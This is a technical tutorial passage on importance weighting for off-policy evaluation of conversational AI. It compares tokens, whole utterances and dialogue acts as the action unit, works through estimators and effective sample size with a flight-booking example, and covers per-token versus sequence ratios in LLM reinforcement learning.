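# Choosing the action unit for importance weighting in dialogue: tokens, utterances or dialogue acts

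## What importance weighting needs from a log of conversations

Importance weighting is a statistical method for estimating how one decision-making system would have performed, using records of what another system did. For example, a team might have 10,000 logged conversations from its flight-booking assistant, each labeled with whether the user got the booking they wanted. The team could use importance weighting to estimate what share of those users would have succeeded with a new language model.

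Testing the new model on live users would show how well it performs, but *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logs, describes such tests as often costly and risky. Simulated users are cheaper, but their errors build up over a conversation, and *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) calls the results often unreliable for that reason. Importance weighting, a method from the field of off-policy evaluation, reuses the old model's logged conversations. It weights each one by how much more or less likely the new model is than the old one to produce the same responses.

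A *session* is one whole conversation. The *context* is all the information available to the assistant when it acts, including its instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any search results. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context, and that probability is the action's *propensity*. The old assistant is the *logging policy*, $\pi_0$, and the new one is the *target policy*, $\pi_1$. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) defines a policy the same way for rankings, recommended items and the tokens of a language model, so results from recommender systems carry over to dialogue more or less directly. The *value* $V(\pi)$ of a policy is the average outcome from deploying it, which is the success rate when outcomes are labelled 1 for success and 0 for failure.

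### The identity for one turn

Suppose for now that the two assistants differ only in their first reply. A session then comes down to one context $x$, one action $a$ and one outcome $r$, and the whole method rests on multiplying and dividing by the same number:

$$V(\pi_1)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\,w\,r\,]$$

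The fraction $w=\pi_1(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is the *importance ratio*, or weight. The last expression is an average over conversations that the old assistant held, which are the data the team has. It contains no model of the user. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) shows why by writing out the ratio for longer interactions. The probabilities of everything outside the policy are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel, leaving only the product of the policies' ratios over the turns.

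In a toy example, a user writes that she needs a flight to Lisbon on Friday. The old assistant asks for the departure city 80% of the time and otherwise lists flights from a guessed airport. The new one asks 40% of the time and lists flights 60% of the time. Asking leads to a booking in 70% of sessions, and listing does in 40%. So the old assistant succeeds 64% of the time and the new one would succeed 52% of the time. The team doesn't know the second figure, but it can compute a weight of $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for each session in which the old assistant asked and $0.6/0.2=3$ for each session in which it listed flights. In a log of 10,000 sessions, about 8,000 have the question, with 5,600 bookings, and 2,000 have the list, with 800 bookings. The weighted average is $(5{,}600\times0.5+800\times3)/10{,}000=0.52$, which matches the new assistant's success rate.

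This works only under conditions, and each of them sits at a definite place in the identity.

The division requires $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ to be above zero wherever $\pi_1(a\mid x)$ is, which is called the *support* condition. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it typically rules out a deterministic logging policy. If the old assistant had always asked, every session would carry a weight of 0.4 and the estimate would be $0.4\times0.7=0.28$. This estimate leaves out the 60% of cases in which the new assistant lists flights, and so in effect counts them all as failures. The condition is much harder to meet, or even to check, when the actions are free text instead of two options.

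The team also has to know both propensities. For a language model, this means keeping the old model, its instructions and its sampling settings, since each affects the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always emits its most likely next token, so the policy that ran gave one text probability 1 and all others 0. The token probabilities that the model still computes are therefore not the propensities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) has logs of this sort and acknowledges that the token likelihoods in its importance-weighting baselines are only proxies for the real propensities.

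If nobody recorded the propensities, the team can estimate them from the log. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this by training classifiers to predict which tool and which style the coach would choose at each turn. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for styles (expected calibration error). Importance weights divide by these probabilities, so the errors carry over into the weights.

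Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that propensities estimated from the same data often gave a lower error than the true ones. The toy case shows how. If the first 200 sessions happen to contain 50 lists instead of the expected 40, with 20 successes, and 150 questions, with 105 successes, the true propensities give an estimate of 0.5625. The observed frequencies, 0.25 and 0.75, give 0.52 because they correct for the extra lists. But this correction relies on having two actions that each occur many times, so it doesn't work for a sentence that appears only once in the log.

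The third condition, which the derivation assumes, is that $\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]$ is the same for both policies. It fails when something outside the recorded context influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose the old assistant could see frequent flyers' home airports and listed flights for them straight away, but the log omitted that field. Listing flights straight away would then look far better than it is for a new assistant that has to guess the airport. If the log stores everything a language model read, the only other influence on its reply was a random draw unrelated to the user. The risk then comes from the surrounding product, for example a router that sends difficult customers to a different model version without recording it.

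Jiang and Li (2015) also note, in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, that the target policy, here the new model, must not depend on the samples used to evaluate it. If the team fine-tuned the new model on successful sessions from this log, it needs other sessions for the estimate.

### Four ways to turn weights into an estimate

The *ordinary* estimator is the identity with an average in place of the expectation:

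$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i$$

It is unbiased under the conditions above, meaning it is right on average over repeated logs, but its variance can be very large when a few weights dominate.

The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Self-normalisation usually lowers the variance but adds a bias that shrinks as the log grows. In the unlucky 200 sessions the weights add up to 225, so the ordinary estimator would report a success rate of 112.5% if every user had succeeded. A self-normalised estimate can't exceed 100%. On the actual labels it is 0.50, which is closer to the true rate of 0.52 than the ordinary estimate of 0.5625. When support fails, though, self-normalisation errs in a different direction. For the old assistant that always asked, it gives 0.70, because it applies the success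 rate of the questions to the unseen lists.

Jeunen and Gupta prove that a simple alternative does at least as well as self-normalisation in large logs. It subtracts a constant $\beta$ from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards, with $\beta$ chosen to minimise the variance. Self-normalisation behaves like the same estimator with $\beta$ fixed at the target's value, which is generally not the best choice. The gain depends on how much the policies differ. In the toy case with 10,000 sessions, the standard error falls only from 0.0071 to 0.0069, and Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples.

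*Clipping* replaces each weight by $\min(w_i,M)$ for some ceiling $M$. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) credits the method to Ionides in 2008. Clipping lowers the variance but introduces a bias, which *Double Clipping* (2023) describes as downward for the ordinary estimator. In the toy case, a ceiling of 2 lowers the estimate from 0.52 to 0.44. If the team also self-normalises, the estimate is 0.55, which is too high because clipping has shifted the mix of sessions back towards the old assistant's.

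The effect of clipping depends on whether any weights are extreme. The health-coaching evaluation clipped at $M=50$, which changed at most 0.29% of its ratios. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark from outside dialogue, found no benefit from clipping at 50 when propensities were at least 2%, because no weight could then exceed 50. When the minimum propensity was 0.5%, which allows weights up to 200, clipping reduced the median error from 0.111 to 0.090.

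The *doubly robust* estimator adds a model $\hat R(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome, which the team fits on separate data. For one turn, Jiang and Li give it as

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat V(x_i)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat R(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat V(x)=\sum_a\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\hat R(x,a)$$

The estimate comes mainly from the predicted outcomes, and the weights only correct the prediction errors. With correct propensities, the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions reduce its variance, but the team has to build a second model. Jiang and Li show that the method reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the random choice of action. The randomness in users' behaviour remains and is still multiplied by the weights. In the toy case, even a perfect $\hat R$ only reduces the ordinary estimator's standard error from 0.0077 to 0.0069.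 When actions are texts, the sum in $\hat V(x)$ runs over every reply the new model could write, so the team has to sample some replies and average their predicted outcomes.

Thomas and Brunskill extend this estimator to interactions of unknown length and also propose a self-normalised version. Their reasoning, which applies to everything above, is that mean squared error is variance plus squared bias, so someone who wants the most accurate estimate should accept a little bias if it removes a lot of variance. They describe the self-normalised version as biased towards the *logging* policy, whose performance it estimates when there is only one logged trajectory. The estimate moves towards the target policy's performance as data accumulate. A team with too little usable data may therefore get back roughly the old assistant's success rate and conclude that the new model is about as good.

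### How much of the log is left

The usual measure of usable data is the *effective sample size* (ESS), the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Equal weights give an ESS of $n$. If one weight is much larger than the rest, the ESS is close to 1. In the toy case it is $10{,}000^2/(8{,}000\times0.25+2{,}000\times9)=5{,}000$, half the number of logged conversations, even though the two assistants choose between the same two replies. This is a good approximation here, because the self-normalised estimate is about as precise as one from 4,900 live conversations with the new assistant.

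It may not be as good elsewhere. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the approximations behind the formula and find several defects. The ESS it gives never falls below 1, even for an estimator with infinite variance. The formula also ignores the outcome, so the same weights can give the same ESS for a decent estimate of the success rate and a hopeless estimate of some rare event, such as a user filing a complaint.

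For a log of conversations, the worst defect of the ESS formula may be that it uses only the relative sizes of the weights. In the earlier example of the old assistant that always asked, all the weights equal 0.4, so the ESS is a perfect 10,000 even though the estimate is badly wrong. Checking the average weight takes almost no extra work and reveals the problem, because the average should be close to 1. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that this property breaks when the target policy moves outside the range of the logged actions, and that self-normalisation is then no longer guaranteed to be right even with an unlimited log. An average far below 1 means either that support is missing or that the log happened to miss a few rare sessions with huge weights.

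### What counts as the action

So far an action has been "asks" or "lists", but the log contains the old assistant's sentences, such as "Which city are you flying from?" The identity doesn't specify what $a$ stands for. The *action unit* is whatever the team treats as one decision by the system when it forms the ratio, and there are three standard choices.

If the unit is the *token*, the sentence is a series of decisions, first "Which", then "city", and so on until a marker that ends the turn. (Real tokenisers may split the words differently.) The context of each decision includes the tokens before it. If the unit is the *utterance*, the only decision is the complete text that the system sends in one turn, and its propensity is the product of its tokens' propensities. If the unit is the *dialogue act*, the decision is a category for what the utterance does, here asking for the departure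 city, and its propensity is the sum of the propensities of all texts in that category.

Suppose the old assistant used this exact wording in 20% of its first replies, and the new one would use it in 0.2%, because it nearly always writes "Where are you flying from?" when it asks.

| Action unit | Logged action | Old propensity | New propensity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "Which" (the first of the series) | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
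| Utterance | "Which city are you flying from?" | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Dialogue act | asks for the departure city | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The same logged sentence gets a weight of 0.01 if the action is the exact wording and 0.5 if it is the dialogue act, even though neither model changes. It is also easy to compute the wording's weight when you mean the act's. The agents in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* write text that a program maps to an executable action. The exact propensity of that action is a sum over all the texts that lead to it, but the paper's likelihood-based baselines score only one standard wording. In the table, that would mean using 0.01 for the act instead of 0.5.

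Which weight is right depends on how users respond to the wording. If they type "Boston" in answer to either wording, a weight of 0.01 nearly discards a session that is informative about the new assistant. But the new assistant might instead ask for the city, the dates, the number of bags and a loyalty number in one long paragraph, and some users would give up. This is still asking for the departure city, so a weight of 0.5 would treat the response to the short question as evidence about the long one. In terms of the identity, the average outcome given the context and the act would then differ between the two assistants because the action leaves out the wording.

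People who evaluate conversational systems have made quite different choices about which differences between two texts should change the weight. The health-coaching study weighted choices of tool and style and ignored the text. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2021) describes the strategic decision in such systems as whether to ask another question or make a recommendation. *OTROPE* doesn't use categories and makes its correction in a space of embeddings, numerical representations in which texts of similar meaning lie close together.

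## Weighting by tokens and why the ratio grows with length

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, so the token seems the obvious action unit. It is also convenient, because the team can feed a logged reply to the new model and read off the probability of each token given the text before it, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this takes one forward pass through the model, which is typically much faster than generating a reply.

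If the logged reply $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the *per-token ratio* at position $t$ is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the reply. By the chain rule of probability, the token propensities multiply to the utterance's, so

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t=\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=w$$

and the product of the token ratios is exactly the utterance ratio. In the earlier example, the token "Which" had a ratio of 0.016. After that opening, the old assistant went on to write "city are you flying from?" 80% of the time, and the new one would do so 50% of the time. The remaining tokens therefore contribute a factor of 0.625, and $0.016\times0.625=0.01$, which is the weight that the whole question had.

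Splitting a reply into tokens therefore can't reduce the variance when the outcome only comes at the end, because every session still gets the same weight. Tokens and whole replies give different estimates only when the estimator drops some of the factors, averages them or clips them.

### Why the weights spread out

Suppose the assistant's first reply involves two choices. It asks for the departure city or lists flights, with the same probabilities as before, and then either stops or also requests a loyalty number. The old assistant adds the request 20% of the time and the new one 60%. If each choice is one token, each token has a ratio of 0.5 or 3, and the reply's weight is their product, which is 0.25, 1.5 or 9. The ESS of 10,000 sessions falls from 5,000 with one choice to 2,500 with two. Each further choice of this kind would halve it again, so ten choices in total would leave an ESS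 of about 10.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the general formula. If the token ratios are independent of each other,

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1+\chi^2_t\right)-1$$

where $\chi^2_t$, the chi-squared divergence at position $t$, is the variance of that token's ratio over text from the old model. In the example it is 1 for each choice. Since the weights average 1, the fraction of the log that remains usable is about $1/\prod_t(1+\chi^2_t)$.

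Real token ratios are mostly much closer to 1, but there are many more of them. Suppose their logarithms are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The ratio has to average 1, which fixes the mean of each log-ratio at $-s^2/2$. The log of the weight is then normal with mean $-Ts^2/2$ and variance $Ts^2$, and

$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n}\approx\frac{(\mathbb{E}\,w)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,w^2}=e^{-Ts^2}$$

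At $s=0.1$, the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. Over a 200-token reply, these small differences reduce the effective sample size to 13.5% of the log. At $s=0.2$, it falls to 0.03%.

| Tokens in the reply | ESS of 10,000 sessions, $s=0.05$ | $s=0.1$ | $s=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,512 | 8,187 | 4,493 |
| 50 | 8,825 | 6,065 | 1,353 |
| 200 | 6,065 | 1,353 | 3 |
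| 1,000 | 821 | below 1 | below 1 |

With 200 tokens and $s=0.2$, half of the sessions have a weight below 0.018. On average, the 0.23% of sessions with weights above 55 carry half of the total weight, so in a log of 10,000 sessions, about 23 count for as much as the other 9,977. The ESS that the team computes from such a log would probably be several dozen rather than 3, because the log is too small to contain the largest weights.

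The calculation treats every token as an independent draw with the same spread, which isn't true of real text. After "Which city are you flying", both models give "from" a probability close to 1, so its ratio is also close to 1. The ratio of 0.016 for "Which" is a log-ratio of about $-4.1$, which would be impossible in practice under a normal distribution with $s=0.2$. Length is therefore only a proxy for the number of tokens where the models' probabilities differ substantially. A short reply with two or three such tokens can wipe out almost all of the effective sample size, while a long reply made of boilerplate may reduce it only slightly.

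The spread also varies between contexts, which makes the usable share lower than the average spread suggests. Say $s$ is 0.05 in half of the contexts and 0.132 in the rest, so the average of $s^2$ is still 0.01. For 200 tokens, the usable share falls from 13.5% to about 6%, because the contexts with the wide spread produce nearly all the large weights.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this pattern. At three points while training Qwen3-4B, they measured the log of the product of ratios up to each position $t$. Its standard deviation closely followed $\sqrt t$, as the independence assumption predicts. But they compared versions of one model that were close together in training, and the growth could be quite different for two models from different developers.

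### Four ratios from the same tokens

With only 3 usable sessions out of 10,000, you would want a ratio with less variance. The literature has several, all using the same $\rho_t$. To see what they estimate, suppose you multiply the outcome by only some of the token ratios. The average is then the value of a mixed assistant, in which the new model chooses the tokens whose ratios you included and the old model chooses the rest.

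Suppose that, for the reply with two choices, 75% of users book after a question alone, 50% after a question with the loyalty request, and 40% after a list, with or without the request. The old assistant still succeeds 64% of the time, and the new one would succeed 48%.

Weighting each session by the *per-token ratio* of the second choice gives 56%, the success rate of an assistant that opens like the old one and then decides about the loyalty number like the new one. The per-token ratio corrects the choice at one position but keeps the old assistant's distribution for the text before it. So 80% of the replies in this estimate still begin with a question, although the new assistant would ask only 40% of the time.

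The *prefix ratio* multiplies all the ratios up to and including position $t$. At the first choice it gives 52%, the success rate of an assistant that opens like the new one and finishes like the old one. At the last position it equals the *full product*, which gives the correct 48%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the prefix ratio is unbiased for any quantity determined by the text up to position $t$. They also prove that it has strictly lower variance than the full product if the models still differ after $t$, because the later ratios average 1 whatever came before and so add only noise. They trace the idea to per-decision importance sampling, a method from 2000. The prefix ratio doesn't help with a single reply, since the user reacts only once the reply is complete, but it can help when outcomes arrive between turns.

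The *length-normalised ratio* is $w^{1/T}$, the geometric mean of the token ratios. A reply of 200 tokens with a total log-ratio of 4 has a weight of $e^4=54.6$, and its length-normalised ratio is $e^{4/200}=1.02$. This number is no longer an importance weight. Multiplying the old model's probability for a text by it gives

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}=\pi_0(a\mid x)^{1-1/T}\,\pi_1(a\mid x)^{1/T}$$

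For a 200-token reply, the new model's probability has an exponent of only 0.005. *ReSPO* (2026) credits Shen and colleagues with the observation that the implied target gets closer to the old policy as the reply gets longer. Replies of different lengths can also get the same weight even when their likelihood ratios differ. A 20-token reply with a log-ratio of 0.4 is 1.5 times as likely under the new model as under the old one, and it also gets a weight of 1.02.

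In the two-choice example, the length-normalised ratio gives an estimate of 56% after self-normalisation, about halfway between the two assistants' success rates. With 200 tokens, the estimate would usually be very close to the old assistant's success rate.

| Ratio | Formula | Whose value it estimates from the final outcome | ESS of 10,000 sessions ($T=200$, $s=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token | $\rho_t$ | The old assistant, with the new one choosing token $t$ | 9,608 |
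| Prefix | $\prod_{u\le t}\rho_u$ | The new assistant up to token $t$, the old one after it | 183 at $t=100$ |
| Full product | $\prod_{u\le T}\rho_u$ | The new assistant | 3 |
| Length-normalised | $\left(\prod_{u\le T}\rho_u\right)^{1/T}$ | A blend, nearly all of it the old assistant | 9,998 |

Only the full product gives an unbiased estimate of the new assistant's success rate, and it has by far the highest variance. Length normalisation removes nearly all of the difference between the models, which makes the weights very even. The length-normalised ratio therefore does best on the usual checks, with an almost perfect ESS and an average weight of 0.98, close enough to 1 that a team checking the average would see nothing wrong.

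There is a better way to use per-token ratios, which is to start from the old assistant's success rate and add up the change that each token makes on its own:

$$\hat V_{\text{local}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\Big(1+\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}(\rho_{i,t}-1)\Big)$$

In the two-choice example, the first choice lowers the success rate by 12 points and the second by 8, so the estimate is 44%, but the true rate is 48%. The estimate is wrong because the loyalty request puts users off only after a question, and the new assistant asks fewer questions. If the effects of the two choices added up, the estimate would be exact.

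This estimate also has much lower variance. For 10,000 sessions of 200 tokens each and $s=0.2$, its standard error is at most about 0.03, while the standard error of the ordinary estimator with the full product can be 0.5. However, the team doesn't know how large the bias is.

### How large the error of the local estimate can be

This local estimate corresponds to a quantity already used in training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use one batch of answers for several updates, so the model changes a little after writing them. To correct for this, they use importance ratios between the current model and the version that wrote the answers.

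Han and Hu show that the choice of unit determines which objective training optimizes. Ratios for whole answers give an unbiased gradient for the true objective, the new policy's average score, while per-token ratios give one for a *surrogate objective*, which applies the new policy's choices to text that the old policy wrote. The surrogate is a linear approximation to the true objective around the old policy, so a change that improves the surrogate also improves the true objective when the two policies are close enough.

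Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a training method from NVIDIA, give a bound on the gap between the two:

$$|J-L|\le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

$J$ is the true value of the new policy, and $L$ is the surrogate's estimate of it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens, and $\varepsilon_t$ is its highest value at position $t$ over all possible preceding texts. $A_{\max}$ is an upper bound on how much a single token can change the expected outcome, and it is at most 1 when outcomes are either 0 or 1.

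The surrogate is wrong at position $t$ only to the extent that the two policies would have reached it with different text, which has probability at most the sum of the earlier $\varepsilon$'s. The possible error at $t$ is also proportional to $\varepsilon_t$. The proof multiplies these two factors and sums over positions, which gives the square of the total drift.

For a 200-token reply with $\varepsilon_t=0.001$ throughout, the bound is 0.08, so the local estimate is within 8 percentage points of the true success rate, apart from sampling error. With $\varepsilon_t=0.01$ the bound is 8, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1. For $s=0.1$, $\varepsilon_t$ is about 0.04. The local estimate may still be good in such cases, because the bound is only an upper limit, but this isn't guaranteed. I expect the local estimate to be most useful for comparing two checkpoints of the same model a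 few updates apart.

### Which ratio works best in training

Two earlier methods for training dialogue systems from logs used units larger than the token. In 2017, Serban and colleagues trained a chatbot whose action was choosing one reply from a set of candidates, and computed the ratio from the probabilities of that choice. In 2023, Baheti and colleagues treated a model's whole output as a single action. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual baseline in more recent work, uses clipped per-token ratios.

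*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues against weighting by tokens on the grounds that importance weighting relies on averaging over many samples, while each next-token distribution supplies only one. That argument seems to count equally against weighting whole replies, since a log of conversations also has only one reply per context. The importance-sampling identity still holds there because the average runs over contexts.

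The paper also argues, more convincingly, that the ratio should apply to the whole answer because the score does. But it adopts the length-normalised ratio for practical reasons. Without normalisation, a few tokens can make the full product swing wildly, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, training with this ratio was stable and reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same amount of computation. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After a single update, about 10% of the subnetworks the model used for the same answer were different, which made the token ratios fluctuate. Averaging over the answer smooths out these fluctuations.

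Other teams have found smaller or less consistent gains. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ESPO*, and Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, each ran both kinds of ratio as baselines for their own method, as did Zhang and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between papers, so scores are comparable only within a row.

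| Source | Model | Per-token ratio | Length-normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 |
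| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 |

The prefix ratio did better still in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, averaging 51.4 on the smaller model and 58.8 on the larger one, although GRPO beat it on one of the four benchmarks with the larger model. But most of the gain may come from the clipping range, which their full method widens in proportion to $\sqrt t$. With a fixed range, the larger model averaged 55.7, almost the same as with the length-normalised ratio.

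Their proof also doesn't quite cover their experiments. It assumes that the weighted quantity depends only on the text up to position $t$, but they weighted the score of the finished answer, which also depends on later tokens sampled from the old policy.

### Why a ratio that works in training can fail in evaluation

These experiments measure how many problems the trained model solves. They don't test whether a weighted average recovers another model's success rate, and a ratio that works well for training can still give a poor estimate of that rate.

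One reason is how far apart the two policies are. Zheng and colleagues set the clipping range for their length-normalised ratio at 0.9997 to 1.0004, which for a 200-token reply corresponds to a full product between about 0.94 and 1.08. Within that range the two policies are nearly the same, so the choice of ratio hardly affects the value. A team evaluating a new model may have replies with weights of 54.6 or 0.01, and in that case the choice of ratio determines the result.

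Training also tolerates a less accurate ratio than evaluation does. An update only has to move the model in a direction that improves it, and if the update is too small, the next one can make up for it with fresh answers. An evaluation has to estimate the new assistant's success rate correctly from a fixed log. Shrinking every weight towards 1 makes training more cautious, but it biases the evaluation's estimate towards the old assistant's success rate.

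Training can also discard data. *FlashREINFORCE* drops an entire answer if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it, then continues with other answers. If an evaluation team dropped sessions this way, its estimate would describe only the conversations in which the two assistants behave alike.

Dropping single tokens can also make training unstable. Hu and colleagues applied the same drift threshold to whole answers in one run and to individual tokens in another. With whole answers, training was stable for 2,160 steps and accuracy on AMC23, a mathematics benchmark, ended at 53.1%. With individual tokens, accuracy reached 51.9% and then fell to 26.3% by step 1,237. They attribute the drop to the fact that a token still affects the text after it even when it is left out of the update.

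The same thing happens in evaluation if a team clips each token's ratio separately. With a floor of 0.5, the ratio for "Which" rises from 0.016 to 0.5, which raises the weight of the whole question from 0.01 to 0.31. The rest of the question still follows an opening that the new assistant almost never uses, so the session counts 31 times as much as it should for that wording.

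## Weighting by whole utterances and checking support in the log

If the action is the whole utterance, its weight is the product of its token ratios, so the variance still grows with length. Whole utterances are still the right unit if the team doesn't want to assume anything about how users respond to wording. The team can then trust the estimate only if it computes both propensities correctly and the log contains the kind of replies the new model would write.

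### Computing the propensity of a logged reply

The propensities have to describe each assistant exactly as it runs, including its settings. For each logged reply, the team can compute the weight in four steps:

1. Rebuild the input that the old model read, with its instructions, the conversation so far and any search results, in the model's own chat format.
2. Add the logged reply, including the marker that ends the turn, and score it by teacher forcing.
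3. Turn the model's scores at each position into probabilities, using the sampling settings from the day of the conversation, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the reply's tokens.
4. Do the same with the new model and its planned settings, subtract the old sum from the new one, and exponentiate.

The probability of a 1,000-token reply can be so small that a computer's usual number format rounds it to zero. Working with logarithms avoids this. The calculation also needs to include the end marker, which accounts for the probability that the assistant stops there. Suppose the old assistant stops after "Which city are you flying from?" 90% of the time, while the new one stops there 30% of the time and otherwise goes on to ask for the dates. Leaving out the end marker would give the weight for all replies that begin with this question, which is three times too large for the reply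 that contains only the question.

The sampling settings are easy to overlook. *Temperature* divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$ and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. Suppose there are four candidates for the first token of a reply. "Which" and "Where" open a question about the departure city, and "Here" and "Sure" open a list of flights.

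| First token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which" | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| "Where" | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.265 |
| "Here" | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 |

The model itself gives "Here" a probability of 15%, but an assistant running with the settings in the last column could never have written it. For "Which", the first column gives 0.50, but the propensity was 0.735. Errors of this size at many positions multiply into a weight that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

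Even with the right settings, recomputed probabilities may differ from those that produced the reply. Han and Hu note that software built for fast text generation and software built for training can give different token probabilities for identical model parameters. They say importance sampling needs the probabilities the generation software used to produce the reply. The safest course is to log these, after checking whether they already include the temperature and truncation.

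Changing the system prompt changes the policy, just as changing the model does. The team should score the old model with the old prompt and the new model with the new one. If both get the old prompt, the estimate is for the new model under the old instructions, a combination the team doesn't plan to deploy. If the old prompt changed during the logging period, the team should score the old model on each session with the version in use at the time.

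Two models may also split the same text differently, for example "Lisbon" into one token or into "Lis" and "bon". Per-token ratios are then undefined, but the utterance ratio still exists because each model gives the whole text a probability. This probability is a sum over every way the model could have split the text. Teacher forcing scores only one split, but the standard split usually accounts for most of the sum. The log should store the old model's tokens, since splitting the text again can give a different sequence from the one the model wrote.

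Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem. Many models write a long chain of reasoning $z$ that the user never sees and then reply, so the propensity of the reply is

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,z)$$

Suppose the new model concludes in 40% of its chains that the departure city is missing, and then writes the logged question half of the time. After the other 60% of chains, it writes that question 1% of the time. The propensity is $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.01=0.206$, but a single sampled chain gives either 0.5 or 0.01. Averaging over many sampled chains gives an unbiased numerator. Averaging is less safe for the old model, because its propensity is the denominator, and dividing by a noisy average makes the weights too large on average.

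If the log contains the old model's reasoning, the team can treat the reasoning and the reply as one action. The estimate remains unbiased because the average of these joint weights over all reasoning chains that lead to a given reply equals the weight of that reply. But the reasoning may be thousands of tokens long, and the user saw none of it, so including it adds variance without adding information about the outcome.

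Having several old models in one log can help, because the team can weight by their average propensities. This only requires that at least one of the models could have written each reply the new model might give. Suppose half of the traffic went to model A, which always asks for the departure city, and half to model B, which asks 60% of the time and lists flights 40% of the time. The new model asks 40% of the time, so with the earlier booking rates its true success rate is 52%. Dividing by the propensity of whichever model wrote the reply gives 28% for the A sessions, because A never lists flights, and 52% for the B sessions, so the pooled estimate is 40%. Dividing by the average of the two models' propensities, 0.8 for asking and 0.2 for listing, gives 52%. To compute these averages, the team has to score every reply with both models and know how the traffic was split, including whether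 the split depended on the user.

All of this requires the team to be able to get token probabilities for text it supplies. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support this for their chat models. Among companies that host open-weight models, they found reliable support only at Fireworks AI. Even there, they dropped 39 of 5,000 prompts, 11 because the old model's scores failed their checks and 28 because scores from a new model were missing.

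The team can catch many of these mistakes by running the whole procedure on the log with the old model as the target. Every weight should then be exactly 1.

### Exact zeros and practical zeros

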